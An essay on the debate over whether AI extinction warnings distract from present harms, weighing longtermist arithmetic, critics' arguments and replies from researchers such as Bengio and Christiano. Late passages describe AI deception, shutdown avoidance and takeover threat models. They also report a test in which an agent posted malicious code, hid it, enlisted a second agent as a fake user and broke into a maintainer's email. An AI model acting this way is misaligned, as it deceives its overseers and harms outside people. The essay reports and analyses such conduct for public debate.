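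The campaigns have achieved little so far. Suchman said in 2021 that about 30 countries wanted to ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and that the United States opposed a ban. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, but did not decide whether the rules will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

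The distraction claim has some force here, though in a narrower form than Khlaaf and colleagues give it. Campaigners and worried companies have concentrated on the most frightening kind of weapon, one that fires without a human. A system that proposes a thousand targets a day for humans to approve is less frightening but already in use, and a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover it.

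## Arguing from the far future

Some critics of AI warnings care less about who gains from them than about how the people who issue them reason, because a warning can distract people even if no company or army profits. For example, campaigners who focus on weapons that fire by themselves can neglect software that proposes targets. These critics object to techno-futurism, which means reasoning about present choices from a predicted technological future treated as more or less certain.

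### Power over the agenda

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought that deciding what to argue about mattered more than winning the argument. Student debaters agree on the question beforehand, but political opponents rarely do, because "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", as he is quoted on Quotewise. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook chapter on his book *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), credits him with developing the concept of agenda-setting.

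If a legislature debates only how companies should test their largest models, it leaves out the software that times warehouse workers' movements, whichever side wins. But critics also leave something out when they ask legislators to choose between real harms today and hypothetical harms tomorrow. That choice omits the break-in at Hugging Face, a loss of control that has already happened.

An issue can also disappear before anyone argues about it. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this nondecision-making, in which prevailing values and procedures keep a grievance from coming up for a decision. One of their examples comes from a study of a small American town whose school administrators had serious complaints. The town held rural values, few of its leaders were professionals, and by tradition it settled everything by unanimous vote. The administrators kept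 their complaints to themselves, so the town never had to decide on them.

An official at a government AI institute might do the same. She thinks the institute should look into the pay and mental health of the people who label training data. But the institute was founded and funded to work on catastrophic risks, and her colleagues joined for that reason. She drops the idea before her manager can turn it down, so no minutes show that anyone considered it.

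Although a nondecision is a non-event, Bachrach and Baratz argue that researchers can test the theory by observing the grievance and the pressures that keep it quiet. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes the term for covering both covert control and a general bias that nobody planned. Critics of AI warnings often shift from one meaning to the other. They also need to show that talk of extinction is what kept people silent. The Kenyan content moderators had a grievance that few people heard about, but their employers' secrecy agreements explain much of the silence.

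### The nanotechnology debate

In the early 2000s, enthusiasts for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, predicted immortality, mind-reading machines and universal abundance. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that ethics was lagging behind the science. According to *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009), within six years nanotechnology ethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic.

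*If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes how people come to treat an imagined future as a present moral problem. They begin with a fair hypothetical question: if medicine could abolish ageing, would withholding the treatment amount to murder? They then drop the "if" and accuse anyone who doubts that the research will succeed of being an accomplice to murder today. Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource and thought such arguments wasted it. While ethicists debated machines that might read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that relieved tremors and depression and could alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch.

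He thought some concern about the future was reasonable, and used global warming as his example of how to approach it properly. People first asked whether the trend was real and then what might stop it, rather than proposing an ethics for life under water.

The AI version of the slide goes from "if AI becomes superintelligent, it might kill everyone" to "AI is about to kill everyone, so we have no time for biased hiring software". Nordmann's criticism applies to anyone who argues like that. It applies less well to people who point to agents that have already attacked another company's servers, because they start from present conditions, as he recommended. He also said that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it underwrites research that somebody is currently funding. Superintelligence passes that test, since several companies are spending enormous sums trying to build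 it.

Nordmann's own judgements about which futures were credible have a mixed record. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should consider the possibility that it would arrive within 50 years. Nordmann likened this to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof, but twenty years later Bostrom's request looks modest.

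Nordmann also criticised the minutes of a workshop on brain implants. Paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and the minutes suggested that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The prediction was too optimistic but hardly incredible. But Nordmann was right that it ignored the difference between operating a device and reading a thought. The 2023 implants picked up the brain's commands to the muscles used in speaking.

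In a 2008 reply to him, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She thought that how speculative a scenario is matters little in itself, and that ethicists should concentrate on whatever will do the most good. If a disaster would be bad enough, in her view, it can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. Nordmann and Rip answered that preparing for an unlikely disaster takes time away from other things.

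That answer doesn't refute Roache, who could count the lost time as a drawback. But it shows that her view, applied to AI, permits attention to extinction only if that attention does more good than the same effort spent on wrongful arrests or moderators' pay. Establishing this requires comparing the two, and it isn't enough to say that extinction "would be terrible if it happened."

Speculation can also help people notice present problems. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) describes work on artificial placentas, which can't yet replace pregnancy. One author imagines a world in which white women choose whether to use them and black women are coerced, which draws attention to how hospitals treat black women now. Someone who imagines a dictator with an army of obedient AI agents may notice how much freedom currently depends on soldiers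 and clerks who can refuse an order. Johnson and Romanis defend such exercises only if the author avoids technological determinism, the belief that a technology will arrive and have its effects whatever people decide.

### Ten billion expected lives

Roache's standard requires a way to compare an unlikely disaster with a smaller but certain harm. The usual way is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people then counts the same as saving five people for certain.

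Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should carry great or decisive weight in present choices. Suppose that a billion people can live on Earth at a time, each for a century, and that the planet stays habitable for another billion years. That makes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives, a figure that Bostrom has used as a conservative estimate. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, its expected benefit is

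10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives.

Ten billion is more than the roughly eight billion people now alive. By this arithmetic, a reduction in risk too small for anyone to notice is worth more than the lives of everyone now living, and so more than any reform of policing or warehouse work.

The calculation treats a person who never exists as a loss equal to a death, although many philosophers think that failing to create someone harms nobody. It also assumes that humanity will be safe for a billion years once it has survived the present danger. If humanity instead faces a 1 percent chance of extinction in every later century, it will last about 100 centuries on average. The future then holds about 10¹¹ lives, and the project saves 100,000 of them. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this objection. Saving 100,000 people would still be a fine achievement, but it wouldn't outweigh everything else.

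A project meant to reduce the risk might increase it instead. Fear of dangerous AI helped justify the founding of OpenAI, which then did as much as any company to speed up the AI race. If a project raises the risk by one in a million, by the same arithmetic the expected loss is ten billion lives, and nobody can measure a change that small in either direction.

### AlgorithmWatch's three charges

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 AlgorithmWatch position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, accepts that future people matter. But it accuses longtermist reasoning of determinism, false precision and an illusion of neutrality. It makes the same accusations against effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good.

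The charge of determinism is that people who assume superintelligence is coming ask how to align it with human values, when they should ask whether to build it and who should decide. Employers in the 1950s used the word "automation" in much the same way. The charge fits Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. But Müller and Spielkamp also cite a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky as a gloomier kind of determinism, even though its headline includes the words "we need to shut it all down". Someone who thought superintelligence was inevitable would have no reason to demand a shutdown.

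They explain false precision by contrasting AI forecasts with coin flips. You can estimate a coin's odds by tossing it a thousand times and counting the heads, but there is no record of past superintelligences to base a forecast on. A survey of AI researchers collects personal judgements, which may look like measurements once somebody puts them into a formula.

This is a serious objection to any calculation that depends on one chance in a million. It is a much weaker reason to relax, because not knowing how to estimate a risk can be a reason to worry more about it. Suppose engineers report that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their report contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times their estimate.

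Müller and Spielkamp propose another route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations could erode democracy and the weakened democracies could then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They estimate that this route is about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they grant that their suspicion of bias in longtermists' priorities needs empirical research. If they are right, even a strict longtermist ought to spend more on courts and elections. Their argument therefore changes what the longtermist calculation should include without counting against the use of such calculations.

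The charge about neutrality is the best of the three. The calculation behind a policy against extinction can count trillions of future lives but has no obvious place for dignity or rights, so the policy may not be neutral even though everyone opposes extinction. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that "ethics is about more than doing the math". If a government could lower the risk of extinction by one in a million by reading everybody's private messages, an expected-value calculation would weigh ten billion lives against some lost privacy and come out in favor. Someone who thinks that rights limit what a government may do, whatever the benefits, would not weigh privacy against those lives at all.

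The charge matters most when preventing a catastrophe would mean violating somebody's rights. It matters less when a foundation chooses between funding research on controlling AI and funding a campaign against biased software, since neither applicant has a right to the grant.

### Where the ideas came from

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that people find superintelligence plausible partly because of a long history that has little to do with evidence. He begins with the RAND Corporation, an American think tank where strategists planned for nuclear war. In his account, they came to treat intelligence as pure calculation. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a "singularity", when technological progress would outrun human affairs. In the 1960s I. J. Good described a machine that would design better machines and be the last invention humanity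 needed to make. Yudkowsky and his circle built an elaborate theory on these ideas, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the theory respectable in 2014, and effective altruists paid for research and placed people in government.

O'Sullivan calls the result "the manufacture of inevitability". For decades, forecasters have put human-level AI about five to 20 years away, which is soon enough to attract investors but delays any reckoning. Calling the central problem "alignment" adds to the sense of inevitability, because the term assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical.

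The early part of this history is poorly supported. O'Sullivan says that AI's pioneers inherited RAND's way of thinking, and gives Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence as the example. But Turing worked in England and published the test in 1950, only two years after RAND became an independent organisation. The evidence for a financial link between AI and the Cold War is stronger. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that military and intelligence agencies paid for most early AI research, and that American funding fell sharply after a disappointing official report in 1966. The agencies evidently wanted results and were not satisfied with predictions for long.

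For many years, critics could fairly complain that the forecast dates kept moving, but that complaint fits the warnings of 2026 less well. Jacob Coxon's date was the end of the decade, which falls within the term of a senator elected this November, so investors and voters will soon be able to check it.

O'Sullivan is also unsure whether anyone planned the distraction. He calls it "neither accidental nor benign", but then says the trouble is how easily good ideas become distorted once politicians and companies take them up. The second claim needs much less evidence than the first. Müller and Spielkamp offer an example of planned influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. But Heinrich had co-founded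 the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is a simpler explanation of why he was chosen.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and modern cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements descend from the eugenics movement of the twentieth century and share members, donors and a utopian hope. They also argue that this hope is why companies are trying to build AGI at all.

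The critics have some evidence that this thinking descends from eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In 2002 Bostrom's list of threats to humanity included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected other developments to make the issue moot.

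The obvious objection is that this is guilt by association. John Maynard Keynes was a director of the same Eugenics Society, and that does not refute his economics. The acronym also groups people who want opposite things, since Yudkowsky would ban the machine that others in the bundle are rushing to build. The argument does not cover Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 extinction statement after a career spent on neural networks.

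Two parts of the thesis hold even if the objection is right. Gebru and Torres, like Khlaaf and West, complain that nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose, and this is true whatever anyone thinks of eugenics. The thesis also helps explain why some people who fear that AI will kill everyone build it anyway, since a person who expects utopia if AI goes well may accept a risk that others would not.

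### Ten percent within ten years

Many people who fear AI don't rely on the far future. Evan Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe at more than 10 percent within a decade. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 10 percent chance means 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now, which is alarming even to someone who places no value on unborn generations. Spread over ten years, those deaths come to 80 million a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who currently die each year from all causes.

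Müller and Spielkamp illustrate longtermist logic with "even a 1% chance" of affecting countless future generations. But a 1 percent chance of extinction already means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the argument works without counting future generations. They also say that the two camps cannot have a dialogue while one uses a method that makes present harms negligible. When forecasts cover only the near future, both camps can count harm to people who already exist.

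This reply works only if the probability is large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on the world's roads in two and a half days. Anyone who leaves the 10¹⁶ future lives out of the argument therefore has to defend the 10 percent, which is again open to the complaint about false precision. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and he works at a company that may attract unusually worried people. If the figure is ten times too high, the danger is still one of the worst in the world, but if it is 100,000 times too high, Nordmann's complaint about squandered concern is correct.

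The far future still matters when comparing extinction with disasters that leave survivors. A 20 percent chance of a war that kills half of humanity and a 10 percent chance of extinction both mean 800 million expected deaths, so someone who counts only people alive today should worry equally about them. A longtermist would usually think extinction much worse, because survivors of the war could rebuild. Critics who suspect a colleague is really arguing from the far future could ask which of the two risks the colleague would rather prevent.

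Spending money on a large danger doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. In a population of 8 billion, it prevents 800,000 expected deaths at $1,250 each, which is less than the few thousand dollars that very effective health charities need to save a life. If the programme accomplishes nothing, the 800 million deaths expected at a 10 percent risk don't justify it, and the money could have helped the moderators in Nairobi instead.

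## The reply from those who think the danger is real

A billion-dollar programme against extinction is worth its cost only if the danger is large enough, and people who fear AI complain that their critics rarely discuss how large it is. The critics ask who pays for the warnings, who profits from them and which ideas they came from. The answers could all be embarrassing without making the danger any smaller.

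### Judging a warning by its source

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel discussed it in a 1934 logic textbook. A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure. Likewise, a warning about AI may be true even if it helps a company raise money.

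In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) comes close to the fallacy by comparing the threat to the plot of a science-fiction film. The 2011 film *Contagion*, about a bat virus that spreads around the world, did not make a pandemic any less likely. But Marx's main advice, to treat the industry's warnings with caution, is sound.

Anyone who can follow an argument can check it, whoever makes it. But when Coxon says that senior researchers are frightened, outsiders have to decide whether to believe that testimony, and they should trust a witness less if the witness gains from being believed. This part of Ball's distrust of insiders is reasonable.

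How much to discount a warning from a witness with something to gain depends on how likely the witness would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would give a warning nine times in ten if the danger were real and three times in ten if it were not. The expert's warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. A company that profits from fear might give a warning nine times in ten either way, so its warning leaves the reader's estimate at 10 percent.

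A company's self-interest can make its warning about AI worthless as evidence, but that doesn't mean the warning is evidence that AI is safe. A reader who put the risk at 10 percent before hearing the warning should return to 10 percent, not zero, after learning that the company was only advertising.

### Witnesses with less to gain

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In November 2026, at a lecture series named after him in Toronto, he said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. For most of his career he had assumed that networks cleverer than people would be a good thing, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. Hinton is not obviously promoting his life's work when he says it may have been a mistake, though he could be wrong about the danger, as he was about radiologists.

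Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, changed his mind at about the same time. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalls reading books about AI safety without taking the arguments seriously. After ChatGPT appeared, he began to wonder whether his grandchild would have a life in 10 or 20 years, and he decided to spend the rest of his life reducing the danger. He has some stake in the debate, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, needs donors who share his fear.

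Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French research institute, says in Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026) that young researchers resign to feel virtuous but keep their stock options. The claim about stock options is doubtful in Coxon's case, since Coxon's shares in Anthropic had not vested, although Coxon had also worked at OpenAI.

In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press to sound sensible. If so, this counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising, which predicts that executives would sound more frightened in public than in private. But the evidence is only one person's account of private conversations.

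Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has not paid into his retirement account for a decade and thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). This is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right, since people have also given away their savings because of earlier predictions of the end of the world that turned out to be false.

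Paul Christiano is harder to classify. At OpenAI, he helped invent the main technique for training chatbots on human ratings, and he later worked on safety for the American government. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

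He therefore has a tie to the company, but his advice would be costly for it. In November he said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Someone trying to impress OpenAI's investors would be unlikely to recommend such a pause.

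These witnesses are not independent. Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades, and Christiano gave his warning at Hinton's lectures. In the example with the odds, a second disinterested expert who had reached the same conclusion separately would raise the reader's estimate from 25 to 50 percent, but one who was persuaded by the first would leave it at 25.

Equally distinguished researchers disagree with those who warn of the danger. Jordan calls superintelligence science fiction, and LeCun is just as dismissive. Bengio points out that people who dismiss the risk often have money at stake too. Expert testimony can justify examining the risk, but it can't settle the question when experts disagree, so the case for the danger has to depend mostly on the reasons given for it.

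### What the warners are afraid of

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and make the decisions that matter on Earth. An ordinary person or a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano thinks many people would probably die. But even a takeover that killed nobody would be an existential catastrophe, because it would end human self-government.

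Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI may be able to do all of it within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement in training makes them better at finding further improvements. If this feedback is strong enough, he expects six months of it to bring more progress in algorithms than the years since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

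There is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly. Christiano points to hundreds of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as it had found in March 2025. At that rate, the length grows roughly tenfold each year.

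But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and research also needs computing power and experiments that take time. Christiano admits that the evidence on whether the feedback would overcome these limits is very uncertain. OpenAI's prediction of 18 months is also somewhat less credible because the company wants investors to expect rapid progress.

The second part of the argument concerns why capable systems might turn against the people who run them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces this behaviour to training. A model first learns to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. It then learns by trial and error, as its developers adjust it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the model acts as though it could still earn rewards. For example, if human raters rewarded answers they liked, it may flatter or mislead people.

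Staying switched on and gaining control over computers are useful for almost any task, so a system that plans well may do both without being told to. Bengio treats words such as "seek" and "try" as shorthand, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. His argument therefore doesn't require language models to have real goals, which Seymour says they lack.

Bengio expects clever AI systems to find loopholes in rules that forbid dangerous behaviour. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he compared them to lawyers. Suppose a developer gives a model a goal and some safety rules in ordinary language. If the model can't reach the goal while respecting every reasonable reading of the rules, it has an incentive to look for a reading that permits what it needs to do, and a cleverer model will be better at finding one.

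Christiano gave a recent example in Toronto. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to help complete its task. According to Field, when a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, arranged for a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and support the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

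Jordan replies that such incidents result from bad engineering, and that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go. Engineers do set off explosions deliberately, in places built to contain them. Jordan is right that OpenAI's test environment failed at containment. But bad engineering doesn't make a technology less dangerous, and these engineers intend to build superintelligence. Bengio also holds the companies responsible, saying the behaviour results from the path they have chosen and could be corrected.

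These incidents show that existing agents will sometimes deceive people and break into computers to finish a task. They don't show that an agent has tried to keep power after its task was over, or that one could defeat a determined government. Those who warn about superintelligence rely on reasoning to argue that it would do both. Hinton compares human supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a tough adult, and says that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Managers often control employees who are much more intelligent than they are, but they have the help of courts and police forces that the employees can't outwit all at once.

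Christiano's estimates reflect this mixture of evidence and reasoning. In September he put the risk of losing control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three, and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable figures. In November he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In his lecture he put the chance of a takeover within three years at about 50 percent, assuming development continues as fast as possible. His 15 percent estimate also allowed for the possibility of slower development.

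His estimate seems to have risen over the autumn, though someone who still believed in 4 percent could also say that the risk was closer in order of magnitude to 10 percent than to 1 percent. The numbers are best read as a sign that an informed person considers the danger large and near. Even the lowest is far above the one-in-a-million chances that longtermist arithmetic is notorious for.

### Do the two concerns compete?

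Bengio writes that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it leaves no attention for other issues. He replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet so that people will focus on children working in factories, and that a democracy can discuss many things at once. He adds that those who worry about present harms and those who worry about catastrophe both want the government to restrain companies, so they should unite against the industry's lobbyists.

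The comparison with child labour is too simple, because climate change and child labour are usually covered by different committees and journalists. Bias and extinction are both seen as AI issues, so they are more likely to compete for the same attention. But Bengio is right that the two groups want much of the same regulation. For example, a law requiring companies to disclose how they test their models could serve both.

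Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the distraction claim more systematically. They turn it into an argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
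- It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and alarmed people. More investment might also pay for work on present problems. The lack of evidence is a fair reply to critics who assume that talk of extinction attracts investment, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

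On the second effect, they agree that executives are prominent but point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives' money gave them influence over policy long before anyone discussed superintelligence. If anything, talk of extinction strengthens the argument for regulation. Self-regulation could still distract from present harms, but companies in most industries prefer it.

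Their answer on the third effect is weaker. They say there is little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks, and they cite Google's response in February 2024, when its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable, and the company withdrew the feature. But a company has to respond to a public embarrassment, so this is weak evidence of which subjects it raises when it has a choice. They also cite OpenAI employees who complained that their contracts stopped them from warning regulators about risks, but a company can silence its staff and still let its chief executive talk about extinction. The claim that there is little evidence has been difficult to maintain since September 2026, when the heads of several laboratories discussed the danger in public within a single day.

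Swoboda and colleagues relied mostly on events of 2024 to assess the fourth effect. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. They concluded that politicians were paying attention to present problems. They explained the emphasis on existential risk at the 2023 British AI summit by saying that international meetings naturally take up global problems.

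The situation has changed in all three examples. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a different law on catastrophic risks. It has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). His veto is no longer evidence that politicians will refuse to legislate about catastrophe. Trump revoked Biden's order, so it no longer protects anyone from either kind of harm. The summits that followed the British one, in Paris and New Delhi, had "Action" and "Impact" in their names, and governments now speak much more about growth. These changes don't support the distraction claim very well. California kept its laws on deepfakes when it added one on catastrophe, and the White House dropped both subjects together.

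The second premise fails if attention is not a fixed quantity. Swoboda and colleagues think that it often isn't, and that a large danger can make people notice smaller ones, an idea researchers have since tested in survey experiments. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning the data a model learns from, and someone worried about loss of control might consider that money wasted.

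Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". This is a reasonable judgement of the argument they reconstruct, but their version is easier to refute than it needs to be. Its first premise requires all four effects, whereas a critic needs only one that actually diverts attention. Richards and colleagues need none of the four, because they argue directly from limited time and money. Swoboda and colleagues answer this in a few sentences about attention not always being zero-sum. They have shown that the critics haven't proved their case, but not that the case is false.

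One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The other six work at universities and similar institutions. Readers can reasonably be more careful with the paper's choice of examples, since an author with a stake in the debate may overlook inconvenient ones. But anyone can check the paper's logic, and rejecting it because of Uuk's employer would be another case of the genetic fallacy.

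### Positions that join the two sides

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023) who gets to decide what counts as safe. They noted that companies were funding AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. In their view, safety depends on the institutions around a model as well as on the model, and technologists shouldn't decide alone which risks matter. To accept this view, people who warn of catastrophe would have to give up the idea that engineers can solve the problem among themselves. Lazar and Nelson also want to limit the dangers of advanced AI, so critics would have to stop treating safety as a concern that belongs only to their opponents.

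Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), recommend evaluating a particular risk separately from the politics of risk. How likely AI is to escape control is a different question from who gains when people talk about it. They fear that if people focused on short-term risks and people focused on long-term risks keep fighting, governments will deal with neither kind. Critics who accept this separation can't use a company's motives to dismiss a danger, and those who warn of the danger have to accept that their opponents' questions about power are legitimate, even when the danger is real.

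In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect the complaints that each group makes about the other. People concerned with catastrophe say that fixing biased software may be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, and they resent hearing their fears called a fetish. People concerned with present harms say that the others are a narrow, privileged group who ignore expertise on discrimination. Yet both groups distrust technology companies, want stronger oversight and blame competition for careless work. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to a factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. If they are right, the incidents of 2026 should have brought the groups closer, because those incidents bear directly on that disagreement.

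The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly takes over, with an accumulative one. In the second, manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken a society. No single harm is fatal, but together they leave the society so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

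*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had proposed something similar. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one, whether or not it could destroy humanity itself. War between great powers is the usual example, since it could encourage countries to build worse weapons. The paper argues that present AI can work in the same way by feeding an arms race, giving states more power over their citizens and making companies harder to govern. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site until it reached an agreement with the government. Governments may also find it hard to make an AI company stop a training run.

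To accept the accumulative view, people who warn about AI have to drop the assumption that only a rogue superintelligence counts as an existential risk, and critics have to stop claiming that existential risk is a separate subject that competes with theirs. But the theory is hard to test, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their own version a hypothesis. Societies have survived a great deal of surveillance and disinformation, and nobody knows how much damage would be irreversible.

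The argument that present harms contribute to catastrophe also offers some critics less than it appears to. Mass surveillance might plausibly help to end a democracy, but the wages of a content moderator in Nairobi have almost no effect on humanity's survival. If present harms matter only for that reason, her low pay will still come last, though she deserves better pay whether or not it makes anyone else safer.

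Left-wing writers who accept the danger ask for a different compromise. Phillips and Futrelle want the left to give up the comforting belief that AI is a fraud. In his podcast *Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely describes a three-sided debate between AI ethics, AI safety and those who want to build AI as fast as possible. People often present the first two as opponents. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he argued that the important conflict is between companies pursuing profit and everybody who wants to restrain them. People who warn of the danger and agree with him would have to stop relying on well-meaning laboratories and take up the critics' questions about ownership.

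The members of this alliance would still disagree about how open the companies should be. Christiano wants laboratories to guard their methods more closely, because a thief could use them to build superintelligence without any precautions. Critics such as Khlaaf and West want outsiders to see more of what the companies do, because secrecy hides the harm. Bengio suggests giving trusted researchers controlled access to the code without letting them take it away, and putting representatives of civil society on company boards. This could partly satisfy both sides, but somebody would have to decide which researchers to trust, and the companies would like to choose them.

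## Does fear of catastrophe displace concern about present harms?

An alliance between people who fear extinction and people who fear biased software will work much better if publicity for one cause doesn't draw attention away from the other. Whether it does is an empirical question, but both sides have mostly argued from intuition. The answer may differ between the public, the press and governments, because a person can worry about several things in the same week, while a newspaper has only one front page and a committee can question only one witness at a time.

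### Why attention may be scarce

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in arenas such as the news media, each of which has a finite "carrying capacity", and a problem needs a steady supply of drama to stay there. Extinction is more dramatic than a pay dispute, so the theory makes the critics' fear reasonable. It also gives them some reason for reassurance, because a predicted catastrophe that doesn't happen is harder to keep in the news than wrongful arrests, which have new victims every year.

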